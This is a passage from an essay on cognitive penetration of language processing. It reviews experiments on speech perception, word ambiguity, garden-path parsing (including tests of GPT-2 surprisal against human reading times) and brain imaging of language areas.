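Recordings of brain activity suggest roughly when context has its effect. In 2010 David Groppe and colleagues had people read a text that made a word in the next recording more or less likely, so the recordings could be identical in both conditions. According to eCampusOntario's *Phonemic Restoration*, listeners reported hearing one of the words, "mountain", more often when the context was helpful. An earlier study had found an effect of context on brain activity 120 to 180 milliseconds after the missing sound. Groppe and colleagues didn't find that effect,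 but they found one at about 200 milliseconds. An effect that early is unlikely to come purely from deliberate guessing, but it doesn't show that the context changed the analysis of the sound itself.

### Two models of the same result

William Ganong reported in 1980 that listeners tend to hear a sound halfway between "g" and "k" as "g" before "-ift" and as "k" before "-iss", because "gift" and "kiss" are words. Two computer models explain this differently, and much of the later research has been an attempt to choose between them.

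TRACE, a model by James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman, is a network with units for features of sound, for speech sounds and for words. Elman and McClelland (1988) explain in *Cognitive Penetration of the Mechanisms of Perception* how it handles an input halfway between "blug" and "plug". At first the units for "b" and "p" become active together, and each passes activity to words that contain it, such as "blush" and "plum". When the final "g" arrives, "plug" becomes the most active word and suppresses the others. It also sends activity back to the unit for "p", a process called feedback, and that unit then overtakes the unit for "b".

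Merge, a model of speech recognition that Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler published in 2000, has no feedback from words to the earlier analysis of speech sounds. It has two sets of units for these sounds. One set responds only to the incoming sound. The other combines the first set's output with information from words, and determines what the listener reports. Knowing the word "plug" therefore makes people answer "p" without changing the first set's analysis.

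Signal detection does not easily distinguish models with feedback from models without it. Pylyshyn warned that an influence within perception can look like a bias, and this applies to TRACE, where activity from a word adds to activity from the sound. Elman and McClelland add that a change in sensitivity would not prove feedback either, because models without feedback can also produce one.

Norris and colleagues argue that feedback is unnecessary. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel Model of Spoken Word Recognition* summarises their reasoning that a system without feedback can do anything a system with it can, provided a later stage combines sounds with words. They also worry that a listener whose expectations altered the analysis of sound would hallucinate. Defenders of feedback reply that it makes recognition more accurate in simulations of noisy speech. In TRACE, the incoming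 sound still affects recognition, so feedback need not cause hallucination, but how much it distorts perception depends on its strength.

### The Christmas experiments

Elman and McClelland devised a test for feedback that does not rely on what listeners say about the unclear sound. It uses the way neighbouring sounds affect each other. Speakers make "s" and "t" near the front of the mouth, and "sh" and "k" further back. Someone who says "k" straight after "s" may not get the tongue all the way back, so the "k" comes out a little like a "t". Listeners allow for this, so they tend to take a sound between "t" and "k" for a "k" after a clear "s" and for a "t" after a clear "sh". Both sides in the dispute agree that this adjustment, known as compensation for coarticulation, occurs while the mind is still analysing sounds.

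Elman and McClelland replaced the last sound of "Christmas" and "foolish" with the same blend of "s" and "sh". They then played a word between "tapes" and "capes" and asked listeners which it was. If knowing the word "Christmas" turns the blend into an "s" during perception, the next sound should seem more like a "k", but if that knowledge only affects a later decision about the blend, the next sound should be unaffected. Listeners reported "capes" about 9 percentage points more often after "Christmas" than after "foolish".

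Mark Pitt and McQueen proposed another explanation in 1998. In English, "s" is more common than "sh" after the last vowel of "Christmas". A system that had learned which sounds tend to follow one another, but no words, could therefore have resolved the blend. They found that such regularities shifted listeners' reports of the next sound even after invented words. They then used "juice" and "bush", where neither ending is more likely after the vowel. Listeners' reports of the blend followed the real word, but their reports of the next sound did not shift. Merge easily explains this combination of results.

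James Magnuson and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in 2003, using words whose endings were unlikely given the preceding vowel. Listeners' perception of the next sound shifted by about 6 points in the direction that the word predicted. In *Lexical effects on compensation for coarticulation*, Magnuson, McMurray and colleagues (2003) replied to a commentary by McQueen. They argued that feedback alone could explain the findings for which McQueen needed several separate mechanisms.

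McQueen, Jesse and Norris (2009), in *No lexical–prelexical feedback during speech perception*, traced Magnuson's result to 16 practice trials. Listeners had practised on clear recordings of real words, which might have taught them to expect those endings during the experiment. The effect reversed when the practice used invented words. It disappeared when the practice used both kinds, although word knowledge still affected what listeners said about the blend.

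Luthra, Peraza-Santiago and colleagues (2021), in *Robust lexically-mediated compensation for coarticulation*, suspected that earlier experiments had often used unsuitable recordings. Before the main experiment, they tested whether listeners restored unclear word endings and whether clear endings changed how listeners heard the next sound. Only 10 of 35 candidate words passed the first test, and 20 of 130 word pairs passed the second. They used "isolate", "maniac", "pocketful" and "questionnaire", each followed by a word such as "sign" or "shine". Participants in the main experiment never heard those four words with clear endings, so they could not have learned from it which endings to expect.

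Forty listeners reported an initial "s" 45 per cent of the time after "maniac" and "questionnaire", which normally end in sounds made further back in the mouth, and 38 per cent of the time after the other two words. In another group of 40, the figures were 45 and 39 per cent. Luthra and colleagues also examined the words from earlier studies and found that how likely one sound was to follow another predicted fewer than half of the 26 positive results.

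The repetition shows that the difference was not due to chance in who took part, but it could still be due to the recordings, which were the same both times. Elman and McClelland had put the same blend at the end of both words, whereas each of Luthra's four words had its own. A blend that was acoustically slightly closer to the word's real ending would affect the next sound even if knowledge of the word played no part. McQueen, Jesse and Mitterer (2023), in *Lexically mediated compensation for coarticulation still as elusive as a white christmash*, reported evidence of an acoustic confound of this general kind in the materials. Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues (2024), in *Do They Know It's Christmash?*, answered their five objections and still consider feedback the simplest explanation of the results as a whole.

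Luthra and colleagues are right that one clear case is enough, because a model without feedback cannot produce the effect. The small number of usable recordings is therefore not a problem in itself, but it means that an accidental property of one or two of them could affect the results more, and testing more listeners would not remove that influence. An experiment with many new words, each ending in a blend whose sound alone favours neither answer, would be more informative than another repetition.

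Samuel provided a different kind of evidence in 1997 and 2001. People who hear a clear "d" many times become less likely to report "d" when a later sound is ambiguous. Samuel found that "armadillo" had this effect even when noise replaced its "d". The "d" that listeners filled in acted like a real one, although nobody had asked them to identify it. Norris and colleagues replied that knowledge of words may help retrain how listeners analyze sounds over time without affecting how they analyze the sound they are currently hearing. Luthra and colleagues prefer an account in which a single kind of feedback affects both.

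Further evidence comes from the N100, a change in electrical activity at the scalp about 100 milliseconds after a sound. In 2020 Colin Noe and Simon Fischer-Baum had people listen to sounds between "d" and "t" at the start of a word. In a block of trials that used "date", which is a word, and "tate", which is not, the N100 to an ambiguous sound resembled the N100 to a clear "d". TRACE reproduced this pattern, but the models without feedback did not. However, listeners had not heard the rest of "date" when the N100 occurred, so they must have been expecting the word because it kept coming up. The result therefore supports an early effect of expectation more directly than it supports feedback from a word they had just recognised.

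### Why a word is not a belief

If Luthra and colleagues are right that words affect the analysis of sounds, this would be a top-down effect within Fodor's language module, which includes vocabulary. Elman and McClelland called such an effect "cognitive penetration" and concluded that speech perception was not a module closed to influences from higher levels. Their conclusion follows if the module analyses only sounds. For Pylyshyn, cognitive penetration also requires the influence to come from a belief or goal, and knowing the word "Christmas" need not involve any belief about what the speaker said.

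One could test the difference by telling listeners that the speaker always says "Christmash". If the next sound still shifted as it does after an "s", then listeners' beliefs would not alter the influence of their vocabulary. If the shift reversed, that would be much better evidence of cognitive penetration than any of the Christmas experiments provides, because none of them was designed to vary what listeners believed about the speaker.

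When the context consists of several words, Fodor could also appeal to links in the listener's vocabulary between words that often occur together. "Axle" might help a listener recognize "wheel" even if the listener had no idea what an axle was for. These links would usually give the same result as knowledge of the world, because people often mention related things together. The reply is therefore hard to refute without cases like Ruth and Clare's swapped jobs, where the links conflict with what the listener knows.

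As Elman and McClelland describe it, TRACE also lets a sentence's meaning and grammar influence which words become active. That part of the model contradicts Fodor much more clearly, but experiments with single words such as "Christmas" do not test it.

### Being told that a noise is speech

Beliefs seem to strongly affect how people hear sine-wave speech. In 1981 Robert Remez and colleagues took a recording of "Where were you a year ago?" and replaced it with three pure tones that rose and fell with the main resonances of the speaker's voice. Most listeners who were told nothing about the recording heard whistles, electronic noises or something from a science fiction film. When the experimenters said it was a sentence from a computer and asked for a transcription, many people could make out some or all of the words.

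This looks like penetration, because the content of the belief explains the change. Someone who thinks a noise is speech has a reason to look for words in it. But the belief included nothing about which words to look for. It may have led listeners to apply their language system to sounds that would not normally activate it. On this account, the belief affects whether the system starts but not what it does next.

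Jyrki Tuomainen and colleagues found in 2005 that the change affects more than the answers people give. While participants thought of sine-wave sounds as noises, a film of a speaker's lips had almost no effect on how they classified the sounds. Once they knew that the sounds were speech, seeing the lips altered what they heard, as in the McGurk effect. This is hard to explain by the kind of attention Pylyshyn allows, which has to pick out a physical property such as pitch, because the tones were the same before and after. It fits the idea that people had begun to analyse the tones with a different system. Fodor would have to accept that, for unusual sounds at least, a belief can help determine whether the module operates.

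Information about the particular words has a stronger effect. In 2012 Ediz Sohoglu and colleagues showed people a written word just before they heard the same word in a badly distorted recording. The recording sounded clearer than it did after a different word or a row of meaningless letters. They later found that the benefit declined if the text appeared more than about a tenth of a second after the speech began. Such a short delay should hardly have mattered if people were only using the text to judge the clarity of what they remembered.

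Even so, the result doesn't meet all of Fodor's conditions. Reading a word probably activates the same vocabulary entry as hearing it, so the information may come from inside the module. Because the speech was distorted, Fodor could also say that listeners were relying on a backup system. That defence becomes less attractive the more widely he uses it, given how much everyday speech people hear over traffic, bad telephone lines and other conversations. He would need an independent way to tell when the backup takes over.

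### Beliefs about the speaker

Listeners have good reason to consider who is talking, because the same sound may be one vowel from a man and another from a woman. Men tend to have longer vocal tracts, which lowers the resonances of their vowels. Keith Johnson and colleagues reported in 1999 that listeners placed the boundary between "hood" and "hud" differently depending on whether they imagined a voice of uncertain gender as a man's or a woman's. In the same year, Nancy Niedzielski asked people in Detroit to choose the artificial vowel that best matched a local speaker's. They chose differently if their answer sheet described the speaker as Canadian.

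Both experiments kept the recording the same, and in both the answers changed in a direction that made sense. Neither could establish that the vowels sounded different, because a person comparing several similar vowels may well use the label on the sheet to choose between them.

Jennifer Hay, Aaron Nolan and Katie Drager raised a further problem in 2006 when they repeated the experiment with New Zealanders. The word "Australian" on the answer sheet shifted people's choices towards Australian vowels, although most of them realised the speaker was from New Zealand, so their choices followed the label even when they did not believe it. Hay and Drager later reported that toy kangaroos and koalas in the room could also affect the choices. An association between Australia and certain vowels would explain these findings, but Pylyshyn's criterion does not count such an association as cognitive penetration.

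A 2007 experiment by Magnuson and Howard Nusbaum, which did not depend on labelling vowels, provides better evidence for a role of belief. They asked people to listen for certain words in artificial speech that varied slightly in pitch. Some expected to hear one speaker and others expected two. The variation slowed only those who expected two, as if they were adjusting to a new voice each time the pitch changed. A preference for one answer cannot easily explain that. However, listeners may have decided in advance to pay more attention to pitch, which both Fodor and Pylyshyn would allow.

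Beliefs about the speaker also affect how easily listeners make sense of words they have already heard clearly. Jos van Berkum and colleagues reported in 2008 that "I have a large tattoo on my back" produced a different electrical response in listeners' brains when the speaker had an upper-class accent. The difference began within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of "tattoo". This shows how soon people relate words to the person saying them, but it doesn't suggest that anybody heard a different word.

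### Both meanings of "bugs"

Many words have more than one meaning, so recognising a word is not enough to know what it means. In 1979 David Swinney tested whether a sentence can prevent the wrong meaning from coming to mind. Participants heard a passage about a man who found spiders, roaches and other "bugs" in a room in a government building. Just as the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and participants had to decide quickly whether it was a word. The string could be "ant", which is related to insects, "spy", which is related to hidden microphones, or "sew", which is related to neither.

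People recognise a word more quickly if a related idea is already active in their minds. Immediately after hearing "bugs" in a passage plainly about insects, they responded roughly 50 to 70 milliseconds faster to both "ant" and "spy" than to "sew". Three syllables later, they were faster only for "ant". Context seemed to rule out the listening-device meaning shortly after both meanings had become active.

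Fodor considered this result important. A system that used everything the listener knew would not have needed to activate the meaning related to spies. Both meanings would become active, however, if the listener's vocabulary linked "bug" to each of them and both links operated whatever the sentence was about. The experiment also supports his view that associations account for much of what looks like intelligent use of context, because the association with spies operated even where it was of no use.

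Sam Glucksberg and colleagues objected in 1986 that the word on the screen might have caused the effect. Someone who hears "bugs" and then sees "spy" may think of microphones only on seeing "spy". Cyma Van Petten and Marta Kutas found some support for this in 1987. They recorded brain activity while people read ambiguous words, each followed by a related word. Brain activity showed a sign of the relationship even when the second word was related to the unintended meaning, but the sign appeared later than it did for words related to the intended meaning.

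Other experiments showed that the type of context matters. In 1988 Patrizia Tabossi used Italian sentences that drew attention to a prominent feature of one meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, one sentence emphasised that ports are safe by describing a hurricane that failed to damage the ships in a port. After hearing it, listeners seemed to activate only the harbour meaning of "port", not the wine meaning. A context that just mentions the right general topic, as Swinney's passage did, may be too weak to have this effect.

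Eye movements in reading suggest a compromise. Susan Duffy, Robin Morris and Keith Rayner reported in 1988 that readers looked longer at a word with two equally common meanings than at an unambiguous word, unless the earlier part of the sentence favoured one meaning. Readers also slowed down when the context favoured a much less common meaning of a word, apparently because the common meaning still came to mind and competed with it. On this view, context can make a meaning available sooner, but it can't reliably keep out a common meaning that doesn't fit.

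Context also affects competition between words that sound alike. Delphine Dahan and Michael Tanenhaus (2004) studied Dutch listeners looking at pictures that included a goat (*bok*) and a bone (*bot*). After a neutral opening, the first sounds of *bok* led them to look at both. If the sentence had already mentioned climbing, they hardly looked at the bone. This may simply be because verbs such as "climb" are linked to animals in the vocabulary. Anuenue Kukona and colleagues (2011) found that such links can be powerful. People who heard "Toby arrests the" looked at a policeman as well as a crook, although Toby was doing the arresting and the policeman made no sense as the person arrested.

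Context can outweigh the usual associations between words. Mante Nieuwland and van Berkum (2006) told participants a story about a peanut that sang and danced because it had fallen in love. By the end, "the peanut was salted" produced a larger N400 than "the peanut was in love". The N400 is an electrical brain response that grows when a word's meaning is hard to fit into its context. Peanuts are much more strongly associated with salt than with love, so the listeners must have used the story. The N400 usually peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. By then, listeners may already have recognised the word and started relating it to the story, a step Fodor assigned to thought.

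The claim that context has no influence on a word's meaning until every meaning has become active is therefore too strong. The claim that hearing a sound involves no information about words is probably too strong as well, though the Christmas experiments have not settled whether that information arrives during the analysis of the sound or after it. Pylyshyn's narrower thesis has held up better for clear speech. Beliefs can lead people to treat a noise as language, prepare them for a particular voice and quickly affect how they interpret a word, but no experiment described here shows that a belief can make someone hear one clearly spoken sound as another. His thesis is less secure when the sound is poor or ambiguous, and defending it requires explaining a growing number of results by associations and attention.

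## Does knowledge of the world guide the analysis of a sentence's grammar?

To understand a sentence, listeners have to recognise its words and work out how they fit together. "The dog found the hiker" and "The hiker found the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Listeners give each word a place in the sentence's grammatical structure as it arrives, which psychologists call parsing.

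People rarely notice themselves parsing, so researchers study sentences that people tend to misparse. Thomas Bever introduced the best-known one in 1970: "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most readers take "raced" to be the main verb and then cannot fit "fell" into the sentence. But the sentence is grammatical. It has the same structure as "The horse ridden past the barn fell", with "raced" describing what someone did to the horse. Psychologists call such sentences garden-path sentences, after the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", which means to mislead them.

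Knowledge of the world could prevent some of these mistakes. A sentence that begins "The evidence examined" is unlikely to go on to name what the evidence examined, since evidence doesn't examine things. Everyone agrees that readers use such knowledge sooner or later. Parsing is open to what readers know if they use it while building the structure, but may still be closed to it if they use it only to check a finished structure.

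### Two accounts of the mistake

In 1978 Lyn Frazier and Janet Dean Fodor proposed that parsing has two stages. In the version Frazier later developed, the first stage builds a single structure using only grammar and the class of each word (noun, verb and so on). Where the grammar allows more than one structure, the parser follows fixed rules. One is to build the simplest structure available, so in "The horse raced past the barn fell" readers first take "raced" as the main verb rather than as the start of a relative clause. Another is to attach new words to the current phrase, so in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" readers first take the lamb to be what the girl attacked. The second stage uses meaning and general knowledge to check the structure, and repairs it if necessary. Jerry Fodor's encapsulated language module would need a parser of roughly this kind.

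Maryellen MacDonald, John Trueswell, Michael Tanenhaus and others defended the opposite view in the 1990s. On their account, readers and listeners consider several structures at once, and every kind of evidence immediately strengthens or weakens each one. The evidence includes how often people use a verb in a given pattern, how plausible the resulting meaning is, what came earlier in the conversation and what the listener can see. "Raced" is so misleading partly because people rarely use it as a passive participle, the way they use "ridden".

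Fodor could accept part of this list. How often "raced" appears in each pattern is a fact about English, and his module's vocabulary might well include such facts. An effect of plausibility, or of what is on the table in front of the listener, would be a much bigger problem for him.

The accounts differ most clearly on when knowledge of the world takes effect. In "The evidence examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable", the words "by the lawyer" show that "examined" is not the main verb. If readers analyse the grammar first, they should stumble at "by the lawyer" just as they would if the sentence began "The defendant examined". Knowing that evidence can't examine anything could only help them recover faster. If readers weigh all the available information at once, they should already favour the right structure at "examined", and "by the lawyer" should cause little trouble.

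### Can evidence examine anything?

Ferreira and Clifton (1986), in *The independence of syntactic processing*, tested this prediction by recording readers' eye movements. Researchers usually measure the initial analysis by the time a reader spends on a phrase before first leaving it. Readers spent longer on "by the lawyer" when the sentence left out "that was", and they slowed about as much after "evidence" as after "defendant". They had also spent longer on "examined" when it followed "evidence". So they seem to have noticed the oddity without using it to choose a different structure.

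The sentences were flawed because about half of the lifeless subjects could have gone with a main verb. "The car towed", for example, might continue "the trailer", so a reader who took the car to be doing the towing was not ignoring what they knew about cars. *Semantic Influences on Parsing* (Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Garnsey, 1994) repeated the experiment with subjects that did not easily allow this reading. It also kept the important words on one line of the screen and compared the ambiguous verbs with unambiguous ones such as "stolen". In both experiments, only the living subjects caused clear difficulty.

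Readers still had a little difficulty with the inanimate nouns, depending on the particular noun and verb. When the noun was a very natural target of the verb's action, readers had no more trouble than with an unambiguous sentence. When the fit was weaker, their reading times resembled those Ferreira and Clifton had reported. Trueswell and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, which weakens it, but it would explain why two careful experiments disagreed.

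The disagreement continued. Clifton, Traxler and colleagues (2003) repeated the test in *The use of thematic role information in parsing* and also varied whether readers could glimpse the next words before looking directly at them. Ambiguous sentences disrupted reading whether the subject was living or lifeless, with or without the glimpse. Plausibility probably reduces the difficulty when it is strong enough. The evidence on whether it ever prevents the first misreading depends on small differences in how long people look at a few words.

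Even given a clear result, Fodor could still deny that knowledge of the world guides parsing. The dictionary entry for "examine" might specify that its subject has to be alive, and the entry for "evidence" that evidence isn't, so the parser would need only its own vocabulary. Some nouns might fit better than others because of links between words that often occur together, such as "axle" and "wheel". To exclude these explanations, an experiment has to use information that no dictionary could contain.

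### Apples, towels and what the listener can see

In a study reported in 1995, Tanenhaus and colleagues tracked the eyes of people following spoken instructions about real objects, such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box." On first hearing "on the towel", a listener can take it as the place to put the apple or as a description of which apple to move. The words "in the box" then show that it was a description.

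In one arrangement, people saw an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil. When the instruction was ambiguous, they looked at the empty towel on 55 per cent of trials, as if they meant to put the apple there. They never did so when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box". In the other arrangement, a second apple on a napkin replaced the pencil. People then looked at the empty towel on 17 per cent of trials with the ambiguous instruction and 11 per cent with the unambiguous one. The ambiguity therefore increased these looks by 55 percentage points with one apple, but by only 6 with two.

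If there is only one apple, "the apple" is enough to identify it, but when there is a second, the listener can expect a further description, which "on the towel" provides. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sentence Processing* concludes that rules of grammar alone cannot determine which structures people try first, because a structure's usefulness in the situation also matters.

This is better evidence against a closed parser than any of the results with inanimate subjects. The words were the same in both arrangements, so links between words cannot explain the difference. The influence is also rational, as Pylyshyn's criterion requires, because believing that there are two apples is a good reason to take "on the towel" as a description of one of them. The context had this effect even though "put" nearly always comes with a destination, which strongly favors reading "on the towel"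 as the destination.

But the listeners had only a few objects to think about and had seen them before the instruction began, which must make context easier to use than it is in most conversations. People also need about a fifth of a second to plan an eye movement, so a wrong analysis that lasted less time than that might never have shown up in their eye movements.

Young children respond differently from adults. In 1999 Trueswell and colleagues gave five-year-olds instructions such as "Put the frog on the napkin in the box." The children looked at the empty napkin about as often with two frogs present as with one. They also made mistakes on roughly 60 per cent of the ambiguous trials, such as moving a frog to the empty napkin, while adults almost never did. The children mostly got it right when the instruction was "Put the frog that's on the napkin in the box", so they did understand descriptions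 of this kind. *Word vs. World Knowledge* (2021) describes a similar change with age, from relying on cues in individual words to relying on plausibility.

Children may first learn the most dependable cue, here the verb "put", and take longer to learn when the surroundings are informative. They may also find it harder than adults to abandon an interpretation once they have formed it. This explanation seems simpler than supposing that children reveal a closed parser that faster checking hides in adults. Fodor gave no reason to expect a module to open up as it matures.

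### White trains and a depressed clock

Brain recordings show how quickly readers use their knowledge of the world. In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues had Dutch people read that the trains in their country were yellow, white or sour. The participants knew that Dutch trains are yellow, so "white" made the sentence false, while "sour" made it senseless. Both words increased the N400, the brain's response to words that are hard to fit into their context, and the increase began and peaked at about the same time for both. If people first worked out what a sentence meant and then compared it with what they knew, the increase should have come later for "white" than for "sour".

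Nieuwland and van Berkum's story about a peanut in love made "salted" harder to understand than "in love". They also found that a story could remove a difficulty entirely. "The girl comforted the clock" produced a larger N400 at "clock" when people heard the sentence alone, but the effect disappeared when it followed a story in which the girl talked to the clock about its depression.

Neither experiment tests parsing, though both are often cited against modular theories. "Dutch trains are white" has the same structure as "Dutch trains are yellow", and nobody could misparse either. The results concern how people interpret a sentence once they have parsed it. They do limit how long a grammar-only stage could last, because people already use what they know about railways within about 400 milliseconds of a word.

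A 2005 experiment by Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout bears more directly on this question. They used sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring the kids," which is grammatical but absurd, so one would expect a larger N400. Readers instead produced a P600, a later response that typically follows grammatical errors. Apparently it was so plausible that someone had devoured the meal that readers took the correct verb ending for a mistake, as though the writer should have written "devoured". However, the response comes more than half a second after the word, and researchers disagree about whether it is specific to grammar. It could reflect a conflict between a completed parse and what the reader thinks likely.

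### Defending a closed parser

That last explanation is an example of a general reply, that the parser might always build its structure from grammar alone while another system checks the result so quickly that knowledge seems to have guided the parser. On this view, listeners who saw two apples first took the towel to be a destination and corrected themselves before their eyes could move.

The reply is coherent, but it predicts at least a brief trace of the wrong structure even when knowledge clearly excludes that structure. Clifton and colleagues may have found such a trace in readers' eye movements, but Trueswell and colleagues found none with their best-fitting nouns. Defenders of the theory would need to say how long the check takes, because no result could count against the theory if every failure to find a trace were explained by a check too fast to measure.

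In 1985, Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman replied differently, suggesting that the parser builds in parallel all the structures the grammar allows, and that context selects among them word by word. They found that readers rejected "The teachers taught by the Berlitz method passed the test" more often than the same sentence about children. Teachers usually do the teaching, so readers are more likely to mistake "taught" for the main verb. Fodor had allowed for this kind of arrangement. He thought a later system could accept or reject an analysis while the parser was still working, but could not determine which analysis the parser tried next.

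The idea that context selects between analyses can explain the result with the apples without any delay for repair. The parser produces two analyses of "on the towel", one as a destination and one as a description, and seeing the second apple favours the description. The idea has more difficulty explaining why context helps with some structures more than others. In 1992 Anne Britt and colleagues reported that a suitable story prevented misreadings of phrases like "on the towel" but not of clauses like "raced past the barn". If both analyses were always equally available, context should have been able to select either. However, Michael Spivey and Tanenhaus later found that a story could remove the difficulty of some clauses like "raced past the barn", as in "The actress selected by the director".

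These limits make sense if structures differ in strength from the start, according to how often people have encountered them. Crain and Steedman's theory could adopt that idea and still hold that context selects among structures. But it would then be hard to distinguish from the all-evidence account, in which knowledge strengthens a structure rather than removing its competitors as soon as they appear. Current measures of reading are too slow to separate these two processes clearly.

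A third defence compares garden-path sentences with the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even after people measure the lines with a ruler. Misreadings can persist too. In 2001 Kiel Christianson and colleagues had people read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Readers understood that the baby had spat up, but many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, although the correct reading is that she dressed herself.

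The comparison with the visual illusion is weaker than it looks. A viewer who has measured the lines knows that they are equal, but a reader who says that Anna dressed the baby has not realised that this is wrong, and nothing suggests that the reader also holds the correct belief. The proper parallel would be a reader who knows how such sentences work and still has trouble with a new one. Many linguists would say that this describes them. But knowing that garden-path sentences exist does not tell a reader that the next sentence is one, so it gives them little reason to parse it differently.

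### Surprise and repair

Language models have given researchers another way to study these mistakes. Perhaps readers slow down at "fell" only because it is so unexpected, as they do at any unexpected word. Psychologists measure unexpectedness as surprisal, which for a word *w* is

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | the words before it).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

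Surprisal depends on sentence structure even though it is defined only for words. Suppose that after "The horse raced past the barn" a reader gives the correct structure a probability of 1/16, and that "fell" has a probability of 1/4 on that structure and zero on the other. The probability of "fell" is then 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64, a surprisal of 6 bits. In "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", the structure is certain, so the probability of "fell" is 1/4 and its surprisal is 2 bits. The 4-bit difference is the surprisal of the structure itself, −log₂(1/16). If reading time depended on surprisal alone, one process of adjusting expectations would explain both ordinary reading and garden paths, without a separate repair stage.

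van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that surprisal correctly predicted that garden paths would slow people down, but by far too little. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, tested this with 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. From ordinary sentences they estimated how many milliseconds each bit adds. They then used two language models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict the delay in sentences like "The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", where someone fed lamb to the girl. Readers took 202 milliseconds longer over the word after "remained" than in a version with "who was". GPT-2's surprisal predicted 7.

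| Sentence | Extra time on the word after "remained" |
|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 64 ms |

The models also failed to predict this order. A plain grammatical error, a singular verb after a plural subject, slowed readers by only 57 milliseconds. Finding another structure for the sentence can't repair such an error, so the larger delays may reflect the work of repair. The repairs often failed, since only 44 per cent of readers correctly said no when asked whether the girl had fed the lamb.

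The models' expectations might differ from people's. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, gave more weight to the predictability of grammatical structure and still got effects that were much too small. People might also be more surprised because they can keep only a few structures in mind and sometimes drop the right one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical structures as they predict words, varying the number of structures kept from one to a thousand. Keeping only a few increased the predicted delay, but it was still far smaller than people's. Removing the correct structure altogether did not close the gap either, because the networks gave the next word too high a probability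 even on a structure that made it ungrammatical.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, got a much closer match by training GPT-2 further on human reading times. Its surprisal accounted for 73 to 83 per cent of the delay on garden-path sentences outside its training data, up from 7 to 19 per cent. It also predicted reading times in ordinary texts better than before. So some set of probabilities can produce most of the effect. But the network learned these probabilities partly from the delays they were meant to explain, and it became worse at predicting actual text. Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train a network in any way they like.

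Eye movements suggest that surprise and repair are separate kinds of difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers carried on from the word that exposed the misreading without looking back, the ambiguity had added about 17 milliseconds, and GPT-2 predicted 12. When they looked back from the following word, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds before they moved on, and no estimate exceeded 29. Changing the formula that converts bits into time would not fix this, because ordinary words as surprising as those in garden paths led to less than half as much rereading time. The researchers sorted trials by what readers did, so the readers who carried on may include people who never noticed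 a problem. Even so, a theory with only one kind of difficulty does not explain why the estimates match well in one case and so poorly in the other. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, likewise found that a model that separates the difficulty of being misled from the difficulty of reanalysis fitted the data better than GPT-2's surprisal did.

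It is less clear what readers do when they look back. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) reports no sign that they look at the words they would need to reinterpret, and suggests that they are more often trying to confirm their first interpretation than to revise it.

Frazier's account includes a separate repair process, which the simplest all-evidence account lacks. But a repair process does not imply that the first analysis uses grammar alone. A parser that used plausibility to choose one or two structures to keep would also need to rebuild the ones it had dropped. Surprisal cannot separate grammar from knowledge of the world either, because language models learn about both from the same texts.

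### What remains closed to belief

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think psychologists have overemphasized the division of language into sound, grammar, meaning and use, and that much of the evidence points to a more unified process. They seem right about the choice between structures, at least in adults. If the parser ignored the situation until it had settled on a structure, people should have looked at the empty towel however many apples there were. Such a parser could fit the results only if it then checked the structure against the situation extremely quickly, and there is little independent evidence for such a check.

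In all these experiments, knowledge helped people choose a structure that English grammar already allowed. None of them shows that a belief can add to the structures available or change the grammar a person uses. Knowledge also has a limited effect on which structure people choose. It often fails to prevent a misreading when the misleading structure is much more common, and it often fails to correct a misreading afterwards.

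The experiments have also mostly varied what people could see or had known for years. A stricter test of Pylyshyn's thesis would show all the listeners a single apple on a towel and tell half of them that there is another apple behind a screen. If that half looked at the empty towel less often than the others, a new belief would have changed how they parsed the instruction. This result is more likely, given the experiments with visible apples. Pylyshyn's thesis would then hold for the grammar that supplies the possible structures, but not for the process that chooses between them.

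## Does the adult brain have a system that serves only language?

The experiments on speech and sentences tested what information can influence language processing. They do not show whether the system that processes language also performs other tasks.

If part of the brain serves only language, it should be active when people use language but not when they do other things. People who lose that part should lose language but keep their other abilities. Researchers mostly measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen levels to estimate how active each part of the brain is.

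For years, evidence from stroke patients seemed to conflict with evidence from brain imaging. Some people lost most of their language after a stroke but could still calculate, while in imaging studies language repeatedly appeared to share brain areas with arithmetic, music and the control of attention. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher traced the conflict to the way imaging researchers had combined data from different people.

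### Finding one person's language areas

Researchers used to align participants' brains as closely as their different shapes allowed, then average the activity at each location. But the areas that respond to language vary in position and size from person to person, and areas with different functions lie beside them. Suppose that in one person spot A responds only to sentences and spot B, a centimetre away, responds only to sums, while in another person the reverse is true. Averaging the two brains makes both spots appear to respond equally to sentences and sums, although each spot responds to only one of them in each person. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) attribute the earlier confusion partly to this kind of averaging.

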